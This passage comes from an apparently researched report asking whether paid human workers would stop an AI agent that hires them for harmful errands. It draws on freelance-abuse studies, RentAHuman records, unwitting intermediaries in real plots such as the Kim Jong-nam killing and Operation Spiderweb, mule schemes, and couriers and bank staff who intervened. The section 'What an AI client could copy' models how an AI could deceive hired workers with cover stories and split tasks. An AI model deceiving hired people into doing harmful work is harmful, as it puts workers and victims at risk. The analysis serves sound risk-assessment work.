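These errors don't affect the counts of 87, 35 and 79 applications, but they make the study's totals unreliable and mean that applications are very weak evidence of completed work. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded as hired. Clients may have closed posts they no longer wanted.

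Mehta and Deshkumar suspect something worse: when a job takes only a few clicks, people may do it as part of applying, and the records would miss the work. They suspect this because one of them applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid. The client got what it wanted before hiring anyone. Collecting a parcel is different because the worker needs the client to say where it is.

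### Older marketplaces where workers delivered

Earlier studies of freelance sites come closer to showing whether people who apply for dubious work go on to do it. In *Dirty Jobs* (2011), Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues collected 842,199 job posts from seven years of Freelancer, one of the largest such sites. They read a random sample of 2,000 and classed 29.2% as "dirty", meaning the jobs abused some website or service.

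That is well above either figure for RentAHuman, but the definitions differ. More than half of the dirty jobs on Freelancer were for manipulating search results, mostly by writing articles full of keywords. Many people would do this work without feeling they had helped a criminal. Requests to create accounts, the nearest match to RentAHuman's bulk account posts, made up about 2% of the sample.

The researchers also hired nine workers to supply thousands of email accounts each, and eight delivered. In seven of the eight batches, more than three quarters of the accounts the researchers tested worked. The worker who supplied the other batch had repeated the same 508 accounts to reach the 5,000 ordered. These people had already bid for the job, so the result doesn't show how many others looked at it and declined. It does suggest that a person who applies for dubious online work will usually do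 it, or at least try to get paid for it.

Some of the accounts were more than a year old, which suggests that the workers kept a stock ready for sale. The 87 applicants on RentAHuman may have included more beginners. The pay would have attracted them, since the client offered $15, while phone-verified Gmail accounts cost $300 per thousand in 2011, or 30 cents each.

Freelancer workers who had bid on at least one abusive job made 70–80% of their other bids on ordinary work. A client can therefore hire a general freelancer for an abusive job and doesn't have to find a criminal underground. Motoyama and colleagues had a freelancer reword their paper's conclusion, which described how freelancers help people abuse websites, so that it would pass a plagiarism check, and they printed the reworded version.

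Freelancer itself intervened at least once, cancelling the researchers' request for people to post advertisements on Craigslist. The request was one of 15 jobs they had posted to find out prices. About 173,000 job numbers returned no record, and Motoyama and colleagues assumed that those jobs had never existed or had been deleted. As with RentAHuman, nobody can tell how many of the missing posts workers had reported.

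Comparing sites gives a better idea of what intervention can do. *Serf and Turf* (Wang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) measured how much of the work on several American sites was "crowdturfing", the paper's term for paying crowds to post fake reviews, hidden advertising and similar material. The share was 12% on Mechanical Turk, which enforced rules against such jobs, and 70% to 95% on four smaller sites that enforced none. An earlier count had put the spam on Mechanical Turk at 41% in 2010.

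The sites had different pools of workers, because the smaller sites offered payment methods that opened them to many more countries. Clients who wanted spam may also have moved from Mechanical Turk to the other sites, in which case enforcement shifted the abuse instead of ending it. Even so, what a site allowed seems to have mattered more than what workers were willing to do. The data contain no evidence that workers kept Mechanical Turk comparatively free of abuse by turning jobs down.

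Wang and colleagues studied the largest of these markets in China. They paid workers on a site called Zhubajie to advertise real shops while posing as ordinary internet users. In nine small campaigns, 224 workers submitted 894 pieces of work. On two of the three kinds of website targeted, more than 80% of the work arrived within an hour, so a report to the site would probably have come too late to stop most of it.

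A tenth campaign needed 300 posts and allowed only one from each worker. It stalled at 204, although Zhubajie's records listed 169,000 workers. Only 99 internet addresses had opened the instructions, so some of the 204 posts probably came from people using several accounts. This slightly supports the idea that human workers act as a check, because a client that needs many workers can run out if only one or two hundred members of a huge site will do a given job.

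### Empty profiles and a reporter looking for work

RentAHuman's membership figures may overstate its workforce even more. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI image and video tools, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. According to this summary, the researcher Christopher Helm found RentAHuman's internal data unprotected online and downloaded 500,000 worker profiles, more than 400,000 of which were duplicates. Every profile showed zero bookings, and none of the hundreds of users Helm contacted had ever received a job.

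This second-hand account comes from a company that uses the story to promote its own products, and it seems to conflict with the filled places in Mehta and Deshkumar's data. Both accounts could be right if the booking counter covered only workers whom clients had approached directly, or if clients accepted applicants who then never did the work. Futurism reported a few weeks after the launch that the site showed apparently successful jobs, including one in which a man in Tokyo held up a sign saying an AI had hired him.

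RentAHuman's revenue doesn't show whether workers completed any jobs. The founder's Y Combinator profile lists $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. But according to Artificial Studio, RentAHuman charged workers $10 a month for verification, so 2,000 subscribers could have produced that sum without any completed jobs.

The best-known worker's account is by Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter who spent two days on the site and whose story other outlets retold. Rogers asked for $20 an hour and then $5, but no agent contacted him. He also applied for a $10 job to listen to a podcast and post about it, and heard nothing back, according to Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*.

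Rogers's next application succeeded almost at once. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to the office of the AI company Anthropic. The delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up and included marketing material. Rogers felt "a bit hoodwinked" and stopped replying. Adi sent him ten messages within a day, sometimes only half an hour apart, and then wrote to his work email address.

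Rogers noticed that the errand had a hidden purpose, disliked it and didn't go. A worker acting as a safety check would have to do the same. But the marketing material made the purpose fairly obvious, and a client with a worse purpose would have left out such clues. Rogers could also afford to lose $110 because he had a salary and a story to write, while some of the people Helm contacted were desperate for work.

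Adi's response differed from what the earlier calculation assumed. As far as Rogers could see, the agent kept pursuing the worker it had chosen instead of moving on to the next applicant or inventing a better story. A more capable agent would presumably do both. Still, persistence might work on a less confident worker, especially once messages start arriving at their workplace.

The last job was putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Rogers took a taxi to collect them and the contact changed the meeting point during the ride. At the new address, somebody told him the flyers weren't ready and he should come back in the afternoon. Rogers went along with the change of meeting place, which was apparently just bad organisation. The same last-minute change might look like a warning sign if he were collecting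 an illegal package.

He earned nothing and had a taxi fare to pay. Every job he tried was advertising for AI companies, so his experience doesn't show what he would have done about a dangerous job. The attorney who wrote for JURIST had also signed up, mostly out of curiosity, so at least two of the site's registered workers were there to write about it.

### RentAHuman at the end of 2026

The site was still running in early December 2026. Its advertised membership grew from 539,000 in February to 776,000 by July, but rose by only about 11,000 after that. If Helm was right about the duplicates, the actual number of people is far lower than advertised, unless the site has since removed the duplicates.

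RentAHuman's homepage displayed a total for jobs in February, but in December its figures covered profiles, countries and press coverage, with no count of jobs posted or completed. The site invited clients to hire people to hold signs on busy corners, compare designs, test software and collect data. It also suggested sending somebody to inspect a shopfront, collect a package or document an event. A client could use physical errands like these last three in a split-up plan, whereas most of the February posts needed only a phone or a computer. Nobody seems to have published a second survey of the posts, so it is unclear how many clients now ask for such errands or how many have been carried out.

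## Cases in which hired people were used without knowing the purpose

RentAHuman's records are not enough to show whether a client can involve people in serious physical harm without their knowledge, but spies and criminals have done so more than once, mostly through lies and regular pay. Their cases give a rough idea of what an AI client could achieve by the same means.

### A prank at Kuala Lumpur airport

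On 13 February 2017, Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, was about to check in for a flight when a woman clasped her hands over his face from behind. Her hands carried VX, a banned nerve agent, and he died within two hours. Malaysian prosecutors charged two women with murder, Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam and Siti Aisyah from Indonesia. Both said they thought they were filming a prank for a hidden-camera show.

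Siti Aisyah told the South China Morning Post that a taxi driver approached her outside a Kuala Lumpur club that January and said a Japanese client wanted someone for a reality show. The client, "James", was a North Korean agent. He paid her 400 ringgit (about $95) for 15 minutes of smearing baby lotion on strangers' hands in a shopping mall. She earned 20 ringgit per customer as a masseuse. Over the next few weeks she did more pranks in other malls, at the airport and in Cambodia, now smearing the lotion on people's faces.

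Another agent, "Mr Y", recruited Huong in a Hanoi bar. She had already acted in two prank videos for a Vietnamese film-maker, so the offer resembled work she knew. According to her police statement, as reported by Malay Mail (2018), she received a January salary of $250 and $20 for a prank that failed when the man she approached told her off.

When Siti Aisyah raised doubts, James replied that the show was for a big Japanese company and that such things were popular in Japan, and she believed him. On the day of the attack, a second handler gave her an innocent reason to run. He told her that the target was an arrogant boss in his company who might get angry, so she should get away quickly.

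The women could see almost everything except what was in the bottle. Huong told police that the liquid was oily and smelly, according to the Las Vegas Sun (2018), whereas Mr Y had given her ordinary baby cream two days earlier. She noticed the difference only once the liquid was on her hands. Two days after the killing, she went back to the airport to film another prank, and police detained her. She would have been very unlikely to return if she had known that she had poisoned a man there.

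In August 2018, however, the trial judge ruled that the women had a case to answer and that he was not persuaded by the prank defence, as Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports. He inferred that they intended to kill, partly because they had rushed to wash their hands. A police officer had also testified that Huong did not apologise to Kim, although she had apologised to a stranger two days earlier, according to the Associated Press reporter Eileen Ng.

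No court reached a verdict on what the women knew. In March 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Siti Aisyah without giving a reason, but this was not an acquittal, according to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*. Huong then pleaded guilty to causing hurt by dangerous weapons, and the court gave her a sentence that would free her that May, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019). The four North Korean suspects had left Malaysia on the morning of the killing.

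If the women told the truth, the rehearsals were the main reason the deception worked. The North Korean agents paid them to do a harmless version of the job until it seemed normal, then changed one ingredient. The agents didn't need to split the task, because each woman could see all of it and still not know about the change. Familiarity made the women easier to deceive, but it seems to have protected the nurses who refused to give too much Valium.

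### Wooden cabins near Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025, drones launched from wooden cabins on the backs of lorries attacked four Russian air bases. The five lorry drivers were Russian civilians who believed they were delivering prefabricated houses. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had planned the attack, Operation Spiderweb, for 18 months and says the drones hit 41 aircraft. Kohanets reports in *Mysterious Ukrainian Couple Behind SBU's Operation Spiderweb* that satellite images confirmed at least 13 destroyed or badly damaged.

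The drivers worked for Artem Tymofeyev, a Ukrainian who ran a front company in Chelyabinsk with his wife. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, they first carried other loads, which strengthened the cover story. But in Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025), a colleague of two of the drivers said that this was their first run. One driver's wife said that the two men had spent the previous two months repairing the lorries for 50,000 roubles (about $600) a month. Either way, their boss had already been paying them, and lorry drivers in the region knew this kind of job well.

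They had little to inspect, since the travel papers were in order and cabins of this kind usually come sealed. The colleague, who had hauled similar cabins for almost eight years, said he would have taken the load himself and implied that it would be unreasonable to take the walls apart to check.

The SBU also screened the drivers for links to Russian security services and wanted people who were "reliable but not inquisitive", a phrase Kohanets takes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Andon Labs' agents, by contrast, recommended nearly every applicant they saw.

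One driver did discover that he was carrying drones, when he saw that the cabin's roof had shifted about 300 kilometres into a 3,200-kilometre journey. He phoned Tymofeyev in shock. With help from the head of the SBU, Tymofeyev told him that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for watching wildlife. No explosives were visible, and the driver accepted the story, repaired the roof with help from a local tractor driver and drove on, according to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*. UNITED24 Media reports that the head of the SBU said a bonus payment had also helped.

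The human check failed more strikingly here than in any of the other cases. During a war in which both sides used drones heavily, the driver found drones hidden in his cargo, asked the one person who had a reason to lie to him, and believed the answer. However, the details come from Ukrainian officials describing their own success, and their accounts differ on how the roof came to move. The driver may also have had doubts that the bonus helped him ignore.

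The operation came closer to failing because drivers kept disappearing. First one left, then another, and then the whole group left for the May holidays, which delayed the SBU by about a month. Like the Mechanical Turk workers who submitted invalid payment codes, the drivers were unreliable and obstructed the plan by accident.

The cargo of one of the five lorries caught fire and exploded in the Amur region, killing its driver, Vasily Pytikov, 62. Mikhail Ryumin was dozing in his cab when the drones took off behind him. He rang his wife, who told him to call the police. According to Meduza's *Moscow court frees four truck drivers unwittingly used by Ukraine* (2026), the four surviving drivers say they contacted the authorities themselves and tried to bring the drones down. By then the Tymofeyevs had been out of Russia for four days.

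Russian investigators charged the four drivers with terrorism and held them for more than 15 months. In September 2026 a senior prosecutor refused to approve the indictment, finding no direct evidence of guilt, and a Moscow court released them. Ukraine had its own reasons to say the drivers knew nothing, but Russian prosecutors had no interest in supporting that claim. According to Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026), the case is still open and the men have to stay in Moscow, far from their families. Other drivers in Chelyabinsk have seen what happened to colleagues who say they called the police at once, which is unlikely to encourage them to do the same.

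### A pick-up booked through Uber

On 25 March 2024 a scammer used the Uber app to send Lo-Letha Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver in Ohio (some reports call her Toland-Hall), to a house in South Charleston to collect what she believed was an ordinary delivery, according to My Columbus Magic's *Ohio Man Convicted in Fatal Uber Shooting of Black Woman*. She probably never spoke to the scammer at any length, whereas the women in Kuala Lumpur and the drivers in Russia knew their handlers for weeks or months.

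The man who lived there, William Brock, had been getting threatening phone calls all morning. The callers demanded $12,000, supposedly to bail out a relative, and said they would kill him and his family. When Hall arrived, he took her for one of the callers and shot her six times. She was unarmed and knew nothing about the calls.

A jury convicted Brock of murder on 14 January 2026, and a judge sentenced him on 2 February to 21 years to life (Dayton Daily News, *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver*, 2026). There is no evidence that Hall knew she was part of a scam, according to Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers* (2026). The county prosecutor said after the verdict that nobody had caught the scammers (NTD, *83-Year-Old Convicted of Killing Ohio Uber Driver*).

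This case most closely resembles what an AI agent can already do. Booking a courier requires an account, an address and a means of payment. Hall needed no persuading because the job looked like every other job in her app, and she had no reason to question it until she reached the door.

Brock was the one who became suspicious, and he suspected the courier, the only person he could see. A plan's intended victims can also act as a check on it, and they often know far more than the worker does. But if they confront the worker, they may hurt an innocent person, while the client loses only a courier.

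### Sabotage recruits who knew and recruits who may not have

News reports often describe all the recruits in Russian sabotage in Europe as "disposable agents", including some who plainly knew they were committing a crime, though they may not have known who was paying them. Euronews (2025) reported that a court in Lithuania had convicted a teenager of setting fire to an IKEA shop. The members of a group that tried to set fire to commercial, transport and factory buildings in four countries on behalf of a foreign intelligence service also knew what they were being paid to do. Courts had convicted two of them by the time Eurojust published *Terrorist group responsible for arson attacks across Europe taken to court* (2026).

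It is harder to say what people knew in the parcel plot of July 2024. Lithuanian prosecutors say that a man posted four parcels from Vilnius containing incendiary devices hidden in massage cushions and cosmetic tubes, according to LRT's *Lithuania says it busted Russian-linked network that planned terror attacks in Europe* (2025). Some ignited in Germany, Poland and Britain. Investigators believe that two pensioners and two refugees in their twenties helped move the goods from Riga to Vilnius, VSquare (2025) reports, but this doesn't show whether the four knew about the devices.

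Investigators eventually counted 22 suspects. Kyiv Post's *Lithuania Begins Trial Into Russia-Linked Blasts* reports that investigators believe most were poorer people from Eastern Europe, and that recruiters found them through messaging apps and divided the tasks among them. This is task splitting, but it doesn't prove that anyone was deceived, because criminals who all know the plan also divide their work. *Trial of five men accused of sending exploding parcels for Russia* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that five of the accused went on trial in Vilnius in April 2026. The trial may clarify what each of them knew.

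The staff of DHL and DPD, who sorted, loaded and drove the parcels as they would any others, were the people who most certainly didn't know the purpose. They too were paid to carry out a task for a client. An AI agent can send something through a parcel company for a few euros instead of recruiting someone on a new marketplace, although parcel companies screen some of what they carry.

A German case shows how hard it can be to establish what defendants knew, even with full access to the evidence. Prosecutors accused three Ukrainians of plotting to send exploding parcels from Germany to Ukraine for a Russian intelligence service. In August 2026 a court in Stuttgart sentenced one to 15 months in prison for spying and preparing possible sabotage, and acquitted the other two, according to the Kyiv Independent's *German court convicts Ukrainian man in alleged Russian sabotage plot* (2026). The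 acquittals mean that the prosecution did not prove its case against those two, but they do not establish that anyone deceived them.

Recruits who know the purpose of a job may matter more to the weak-link argument than those who are deceived, because splitting a plan into separate jobs usually leaves at least one that looks suspicious. The arson cases show that some people will knowingly do such a job for a stranger online. To find them, however, the client has to propose a crime to people who may report it to the police.

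### A month as a parcel mule

Many more people have worked as mules in ordinary fraud than in any spy plot, and unlike in most other cases, there are records from the people who hired them. Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015), in *Drops for Stuff*, worked with the FBI and US postal investigators to analyse data from seven websites that ran reshipping scams between 2010 and 2015. Criminals bought goods with stolen credit cards and had them sent to the homes of mules in the United States, who repacked the goods and posted them abroad, mostly to the Moscow area.

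The mules thought they had found part-time work with a shipping company. They had answered job advertisements and uploaded copies of their passports or driving licences to professional-looking sites, one of which promised $2,500 a month.

The hired workers could see much that was wrong. The parcels came to their homes addressed to strangers, whose cards had paid for them. The new labels carried a false sender's name. In one example, the invoice showed a games console bought for $399, while the customs form described it as used and worth $90, so anyone who compared the two would have seen that the form was false.

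Yet the one mule whose messages Hao and colleagues quote at length asked when the first pay cheque would come, two days after signing up and again on days 30, 35 and 36. The operator stopped replying once the last parcels had gone out. Like the TaskRabbit worker who asked whether his client was a robot, the mule was worried about the client and apparently not about the job.

Mules lasted about 30 days from their first parcel, until the operators dropped them just before the first payday. The figure therefore doesn't measure how long mules would have taken to become suspicious or quit. Hao and colleagues found no sign that any mule was ever paid.

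It was cheaper for an operator to recruit a new mule than to pay a trained one. The busiest site brought in about three mules a day, and its 881 mules handled about seven parcels each in nine months. A parcel was worth about $825 on average, so each mule moved goods worth roughly $5,600. Another site's operator took 35% to 50% of the value of most electronics. At those rates, a mule would earn the operator about $2,000 to $2,800, and a salary of $2,500 would take most or all of it.

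Some mules began to doubt that the company was legitimate when post office clerks asked where the labels had come from. Operators responded before their next batch of mules by banning labels bought with stolen cards and fining criminals up to $1,000 for using them. This removed the clerks' reason for asking.

The operators also planned for mules who stole. If a mule kept a parcel, the operators gave the criminal who had ordered it free shipping on the next one or up to 15% of the stolen parcel's value. If the authorities intercepted the parcel, the operators gave no compensation, because they classed that as an act of God.

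Hao and colleagues estimate that reshipping scams took in $1.8 billion a year, but this total is uncertain because they calculated it from the overlap between the victims of two sites, which was only three people. If the overlap had been two people, the same method would have given $2.7 billion.

### Why thieves run short of mules

Online bank thieves apparently lacked enough people to move stolen money, which suggests that people are not always easy to use in this way. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that stolen passwords are plentiful but nearly worthless by themselves, because a bank can reverse a transfer made with one. The thief therefore needs a money mule, who receives the transfer and sends most of it on by a method that can't be reversed. The mule usually believes this is a job handling payments for a foreign firm.

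In one example, a thief steals $9,000 and the money mule keeps 10% as commission. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the money back from the mule.

| | Before the bank discovers the fraud | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule. The password served only to make the job look real.

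Several facts support the idea that mules are the scarce resource. Researchers who watched one network of hijacked computers found 8,310 bank logins in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer, so using all those logins would have required about 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate from the technology company Cisco that stolen logins may outnumber available mules by up to 10,000 to one. Stolen logins also sold for at most about 5% of the money in the account, which suggests that emptying the account was the hard part. The low prices would also fit another possible bottleneck that Florêncio and Herley name, fraud detection by banks.

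Most money mules do what they are asked once, so their scarcity does not show that hired workers act as a safety check by refusing. After the first job, the bank takes back the money, leaving the mule with a debt and a good reason never to answer such an advertisement again. Banks therefore create much of the shortage, and an errand that nobody traces back to the worker would have no such effect.

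A shortage also matters only to a client who needs many people. Thieves with 300,000 logins may run out of mules, but the plot against Kim Jong-nam used two women, and Operation Spiderweb used five drivers. An AI agent that recruited mules by itself might ease the shortage for thieves, because finding mules and keeping them calm takes a lot of conversation.

### Which plots come to light

Famous cases make deception look easier than it is. If an intelligence service tried ten plots like the one in Kuala Lumpur and the recruits in nine of them stopped answering their phones, the public would hear only about the one in which the deception worked. Nobody has reported how many women turned down James or Mr Y before Siti Aisyah and Huong accepted.

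The public cases leave out refusals, and they also leave out plots that worked so smoothly that nobody looked for the worker. The parcel plot came to light when parcels caught fire, and the Ohio scam because Hall died. A driver who collects a pensioner's savings in a sealed envelope and hands them over without incident may never learn what was inside. Hao and colleagues' data are less distorted because they come from the operators' own files, though even those don't include people who read the advertisement and looked for another job.

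The amount of human contact is easier to compare. Hall's job took one booking, and the parcel mules dealt only with a website. The two women had weeks of rehearsals with handlers who travelled with them, and the lorry drivers had a boss they knew. Four or five cases are too few to establish a rule, but it seems plausible that the stranger the act, the more time a client has to spend making it feel normal, and smearing liquid on a man's face is much stranger than collecting a package.

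The workers in the spy plots were also easy to catch, and they led investigators to others. Malaysian police identified the women's handlers, Russia named Tymofeyev within days, and an investigation that began with four parcels led to 22 suspects. All of this happened after the attacks. Such investigations might deter a client who would otherwise use the same people again, but they did not deter agents who had booked their flights in advance.

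### What an AI client could copy

An AI system could easily handle the communication with hired workers. James spoke neither English nor Indonesian and communicated with Siti Aisyah through Google Translate, and the reshipping operators dealt with their mules entirely in writing. Today's models could do both jobs better, for hundreds of workers at a time. When the lorry driver found the drones, the SBU's chief had to help invent the wildlife story within minutes. A language model could produce a cover story in seconds, but it would first have to find out what the driver could see, since the wildlife story would have failed if explosives had been visible.

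An AI agent would also face less risk afterwards. The North Korean agents and the Tymofeyevs had to leave the country before anyone came looking for them, whereas an AI agent can't be arrested. Investigators can still arrest its user, if it has one, and shut down its accounts if they trace them.

The physical preparation would be much harder for an AI to arrange. In one plot, people had to obtain a nerve agent, put it on the women's hands and point out the target. In the other, people had to assemble about 150 drones and hide them in the cabins. Both plots depended on these people, who knew the purpose of their work. An AI without human accomplices would have to hire strangers to do it, and a cover story about a television show would not convince someone who had to handle the nerve agent.

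An AI may also have difficulty establishing trust with the people it hires. Siti Aisyah liked James, who was handsome and shy, and was a little afraid of his successor. The SBU gave the Tymofeyevs a polygraph test before relying on them, and it had a state's resources for vetting the drivers. An AI on a video call might win some of the same trust, but nobody appears to have tested whether it could keep someone loyal through weeks of odd requests.

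Finally, an AI client that hires through a marketplace leaves a written record. Mr Y made his offer to Huong in a bar, and no one recorded it. On RentAHuman, the task description, messages, payment and worker's photographs would all pass through one company's servers, and much of this material would exist before the worker set out.

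## Cases in which the intermediary noticed and stopped the harm

Unlike the lorry drivers and parcel mules in those cases, staff in British bank branches are trained in what to look for. A fraudster who wants a pensioner to withdraw their savings needs one of these clerks to hand over the money. The clerk's position differs somewhat from that of a worker hired by a criminal, because the clerk works for the bank and the customer at the counter is the victim. But the plan still depends on a paid person doing a routine job without asking questions.

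### What bank staff catch and miss

Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, bank branch staff make an emergency call to the police if they suspect that a criminal has targeted a customer. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the banking industry's trade body, records 12,034 such calls in 2025. They stopped £58.8 million from reaching criminals and led to 136 arrests. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work returned to their branch for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men in the van.

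The banks supply these figures themselves. The amount saved is presumably what customers were about to pay or withdraw, and some may have paid later another way. The totals also don't show how many calls were false alarms.

UK Finance counted 5,289 transfers to scammers that customers made at bank branches in 2025 and staff didn't stop, worth £35.8 million. Together with the £58.8 million saved, this suggests that staff stopped about 62% of the money at risk. The true share is probably lower, because the count of missed payments leaves out cash that customers withdrew for scammers, which staff also have to catch, and scams that victims never noticed or reported.

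A clerk's call usually protects the customer but doesn't lead to an arrest. The totals in Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme* work out to one arrest for every 59 calls in 2022 and one for every 88 in 2025. Most of these fraudsters remain free to phone somebody else, so for them a clerk's report is closer to a refusal than to the report in the earlier calculation, which ends the plan.

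Fraudsters can also avoid the clerk. Between 2020 and 2025, scam transfers made in branches fell by 41%, while those made through mobile banking rose from about 116,000 to 410,000. Much of this shift must come from customers' own move to mobile banking, but only 1% of all scam transfers now pass through a branch, where a clerk could stop them.

Training seems to make a large difference to what staff catch. AARP, an American organisation for older people, tested BankSafe, an online course for bank employees, for six months at 82 banks and credit unions with 500 branches. Each trained employee saved customers $865 on average, compared with $70 for the others, and the trained group reported exploitation at four times the rate, according to Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019). Some of the gap in reporting may come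 from trained staff recording incidents that others dealt with quietly, and the study could not count what both groups missed.

### Cashiers and gift cards

Shop staff do much worse. Fraudsters often tell a victim to buy gift cards and read out the numbers, because the payment is hard to reverse. To see whether cashiers would step in, Bailey and DeLiema (*Protecting Retail Customers From Gift Card Payment Scams*, 2022) sent "secret shoppers" into 23 shops in a large American city to try to buy cards worth $400 to $1,000. A second researcher queued behind and listened. They rolled dice to pick the checkout so that they wouldn't favour cashiers who looked likely to stop them.

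Nearly 80% of the 23 shops had signs warning about gift card fraud, but the shops' controls would have completely stopped only two of the purchases (about 9%) and limited another five (about 22%).

Some cashiers, trying to be helpful, helped the shopper get round the controls. When the till would not accept $400 in one go, they offered to ring it up as two sales of $200, as DeLiema recalls in AARP's *Why Gift Cards Are Gold Mines for Scammers, Part 2*. Managers told her that questioning a customer holds up the queue, that customers can turn nasty, and that people on $15 an hour are not detectives. About two-thirds of some 300 cashiers in a follow-up survey had received some training, but staff the researchers interviewed said it had taught them to spot stolen credit cards, which protects the shop rather than the customer.

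The secret shoppers may have been too easy to overlook because they were graduate students rather than frightened pensioners. An undercover test in CBS News' *Retailers' Efforts to Stop Gift Card Scams Often Fall Short* used an older volunteer who acted confused, kept glancing at his phone, pulled out an envelope of cash and then asked for a cash machine. Clerks pointed him to the machine in four of the five cases, and a security guard stepped in during the other.

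Asking victims gives a slightly better picture. In AARP's *Gift Card Payment Scams* (2022), a survey of American adults, 25% of the 111 people who had bought cards after such a request said somebody had warned them. This figure leaves out people who heeded a warning and bought nothing. AARP (2022) also reports that when a third party intervenes in attempted financial exploitation, the victim keeps their money more than half the time. If half of all warnings in shops work, as many people heeded a warning as ignored one, and the share who got a warning would be about 40%.

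Victims often refuse help. A shop manager in Clearwater, Florida, talked a customer out of paying $1,000 in gift cards for a "brand-new car", according to FOX 13's *Clearwater retail store manager honored by police*. She said that she suspects a scam nearly every day and that he was the first customer to let her help. By contrast, a courier who distrusts a parcel can stop the plan without persuading anyone.

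### Drivers who asked questions

In early 2020 a 92-year-old woman in Roseville, California, took a cab to her bank. She told the driver, Raj Singh, that she was going to withdraw $25,000 to pay taxes she owed. Singh said it might be a scam, but she didn't believe him. He called the number she had been given, and the man who answered said he didn't know her. She still wasn't convinced, so Singh persuaded her to stop at the police station, where an officer came out to the cab and talked to her. The Los Angeles Times article *Cab driver saves 92-year-old woman from $25,000 scam, police say* (2020) adds that the police thanked Singh with a $50 gift card.

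It helped that Singh owned the cab company, so no manager could complain about the detour, and that his client was the victim, who told him the whole story on the way.

Lori Kimbler's client was the fraudster, so her case is closer to that of a worker an AI might hire. On 26 April 2024, a month after a similar scam led to an Uber driver being killed in Ohio, Kimbler accepted a prepaid Lyft job in North Carolina. A woman calling herself Marabell said she worked for an attorney and wanted some "paperwork" taken to Raleigh. At the address, a 79-year-old man with a cane came out, asked for more time and didn't return. Kimbler knocked and found him at a table covered with cash, his hands shaking. She helped him put $6,500 into envelopes, wrote him a receipt with her name and number, and drove off with the money.

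Kimbler, a Lyft driver carrying money from an old man who thought he was paying his grandson's bail, had second thoughts on the road. When she stopped for petrol, Marabell rang to ask why. Kimbler stopped again a few minutes later to see what would happen, and Marabell rang again. Kimbler then phoned Lyft to ask whether drivers could carry money, but was cut off after 20 minutes on hold. She suggested to the old man that he call his grandson, who was on his way to a holiday. Kimbler called the police and returned the money with deputies present, according to The Star's *US Lyft driver caught up in ‘grandparent scam’ saved grandfather* (2024).

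Kimbler had accepted the job and done half of it before she became suspicious. She saw the cash only because the man was slow to count it. If he had been quicker, she would have collected sealed envelopes. Marabell's tracking, which was meant to keep her under control, made her more suspicious. She and the man, whom the fraudsters had told different stories, settled the matter by talking to each other. She believed the story about the attorney and he believed the one about the car crash, and a single phone call to the grandson disproved both.

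The high pay that attracts a worker to a job can also make them suspicious of it. In March 2025 somebody offered a rideshare driver in Florida $700 to take a package to Louisiana. He accepted, but the fee struck him as odd. The 87-year-old woman who gave him the package seemed to be taking instructions over the phone, and the package was a taped-up cereal box. He called the sheriff's office, and deputies found $8,000 inside, according to Get The Coast's *Okaloosa deputies, rideshare driver save elderly woman from $8,000 scam*.

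A parcel clerk can become suspicious with even less information. In late 2026, an elderly woman in Cobb County, Georgia, took a book to a UPS Store to send to Texas. The next day she rang to ask the shop to drop the requirement for a signature on delivery. The parcel was still in the shop, so the manager, Stephanie Reyes, had a day to think about it. She couldn't see the $50,000 cheque inside the book, but she was worried enough to call the sheriff's office, which contacted the family. The woman's daughter got the parcel back, according to WSB-TV's *Elderly woman saved from $50,000 loss in FBI impersonation scam* (2026).

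Luck played a larger part in stopping a scam in Sedona, Arizona, on 26 May 2026, which FOX 10's *Sedona elder fraud thwarted by retired cop turned Uber driver* calls "an incredible stroke of luck". *Retired police officer stops courier scam attempt on nonagenarian* (Giddens, 2026) reports that Michael Thomas, a retired police officer, accepted an Uber fare of about $20 and pulled into the wrong driveway. A woman in her nineties came towards him with a walker and a bag and asked if he was the courier. She said she had to keep the matter confidential. Thomas told her it was a scam, and by the time he took her phone, the caller had hung up.

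### Drivers who delivered the money

Many drivers notice nothing wrong, or don't act on what they notice. WINK News (2021) reported that an Uber driver in Florida that year handed $17,500 of a 78-year-old woman's money to the man who had hired him. The driver cooperated with detectives and faced no charges. Another Florida driver collected a small box of cash from a couple who believed they were paying $18,500 in bail, according to NBC Chicago. Krebs on Security's *Scammers Sent Uber to Take Elderly Lady to the Bank* (2022) mentions a $700,000 fraud in Tampa in which the thieves used Uber rides to pick up bundles of money.

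Cape Coral Police Department's *Fraud Alert* (2023) describes several fraud cases in one Florida city within a week. The callers evidently regarded the driver as a risk, since they told victims to put the money in unusual packaging so that the driver wouldn't know what it was.

Nobody seems to have counted how often drivers stop such a delivery. Police like to praise a driver who saves a pensioner's money, so successes easily reach the local news. A completed delivery comes to light only if the victim reports it, and many are too embarrassed to do so. Researchers could estimate how often drivers step in with a test like the one with gift cards, by booking a few hundred couriers to collect suspicious packages from actors.

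### Reports from people approached for sabotage

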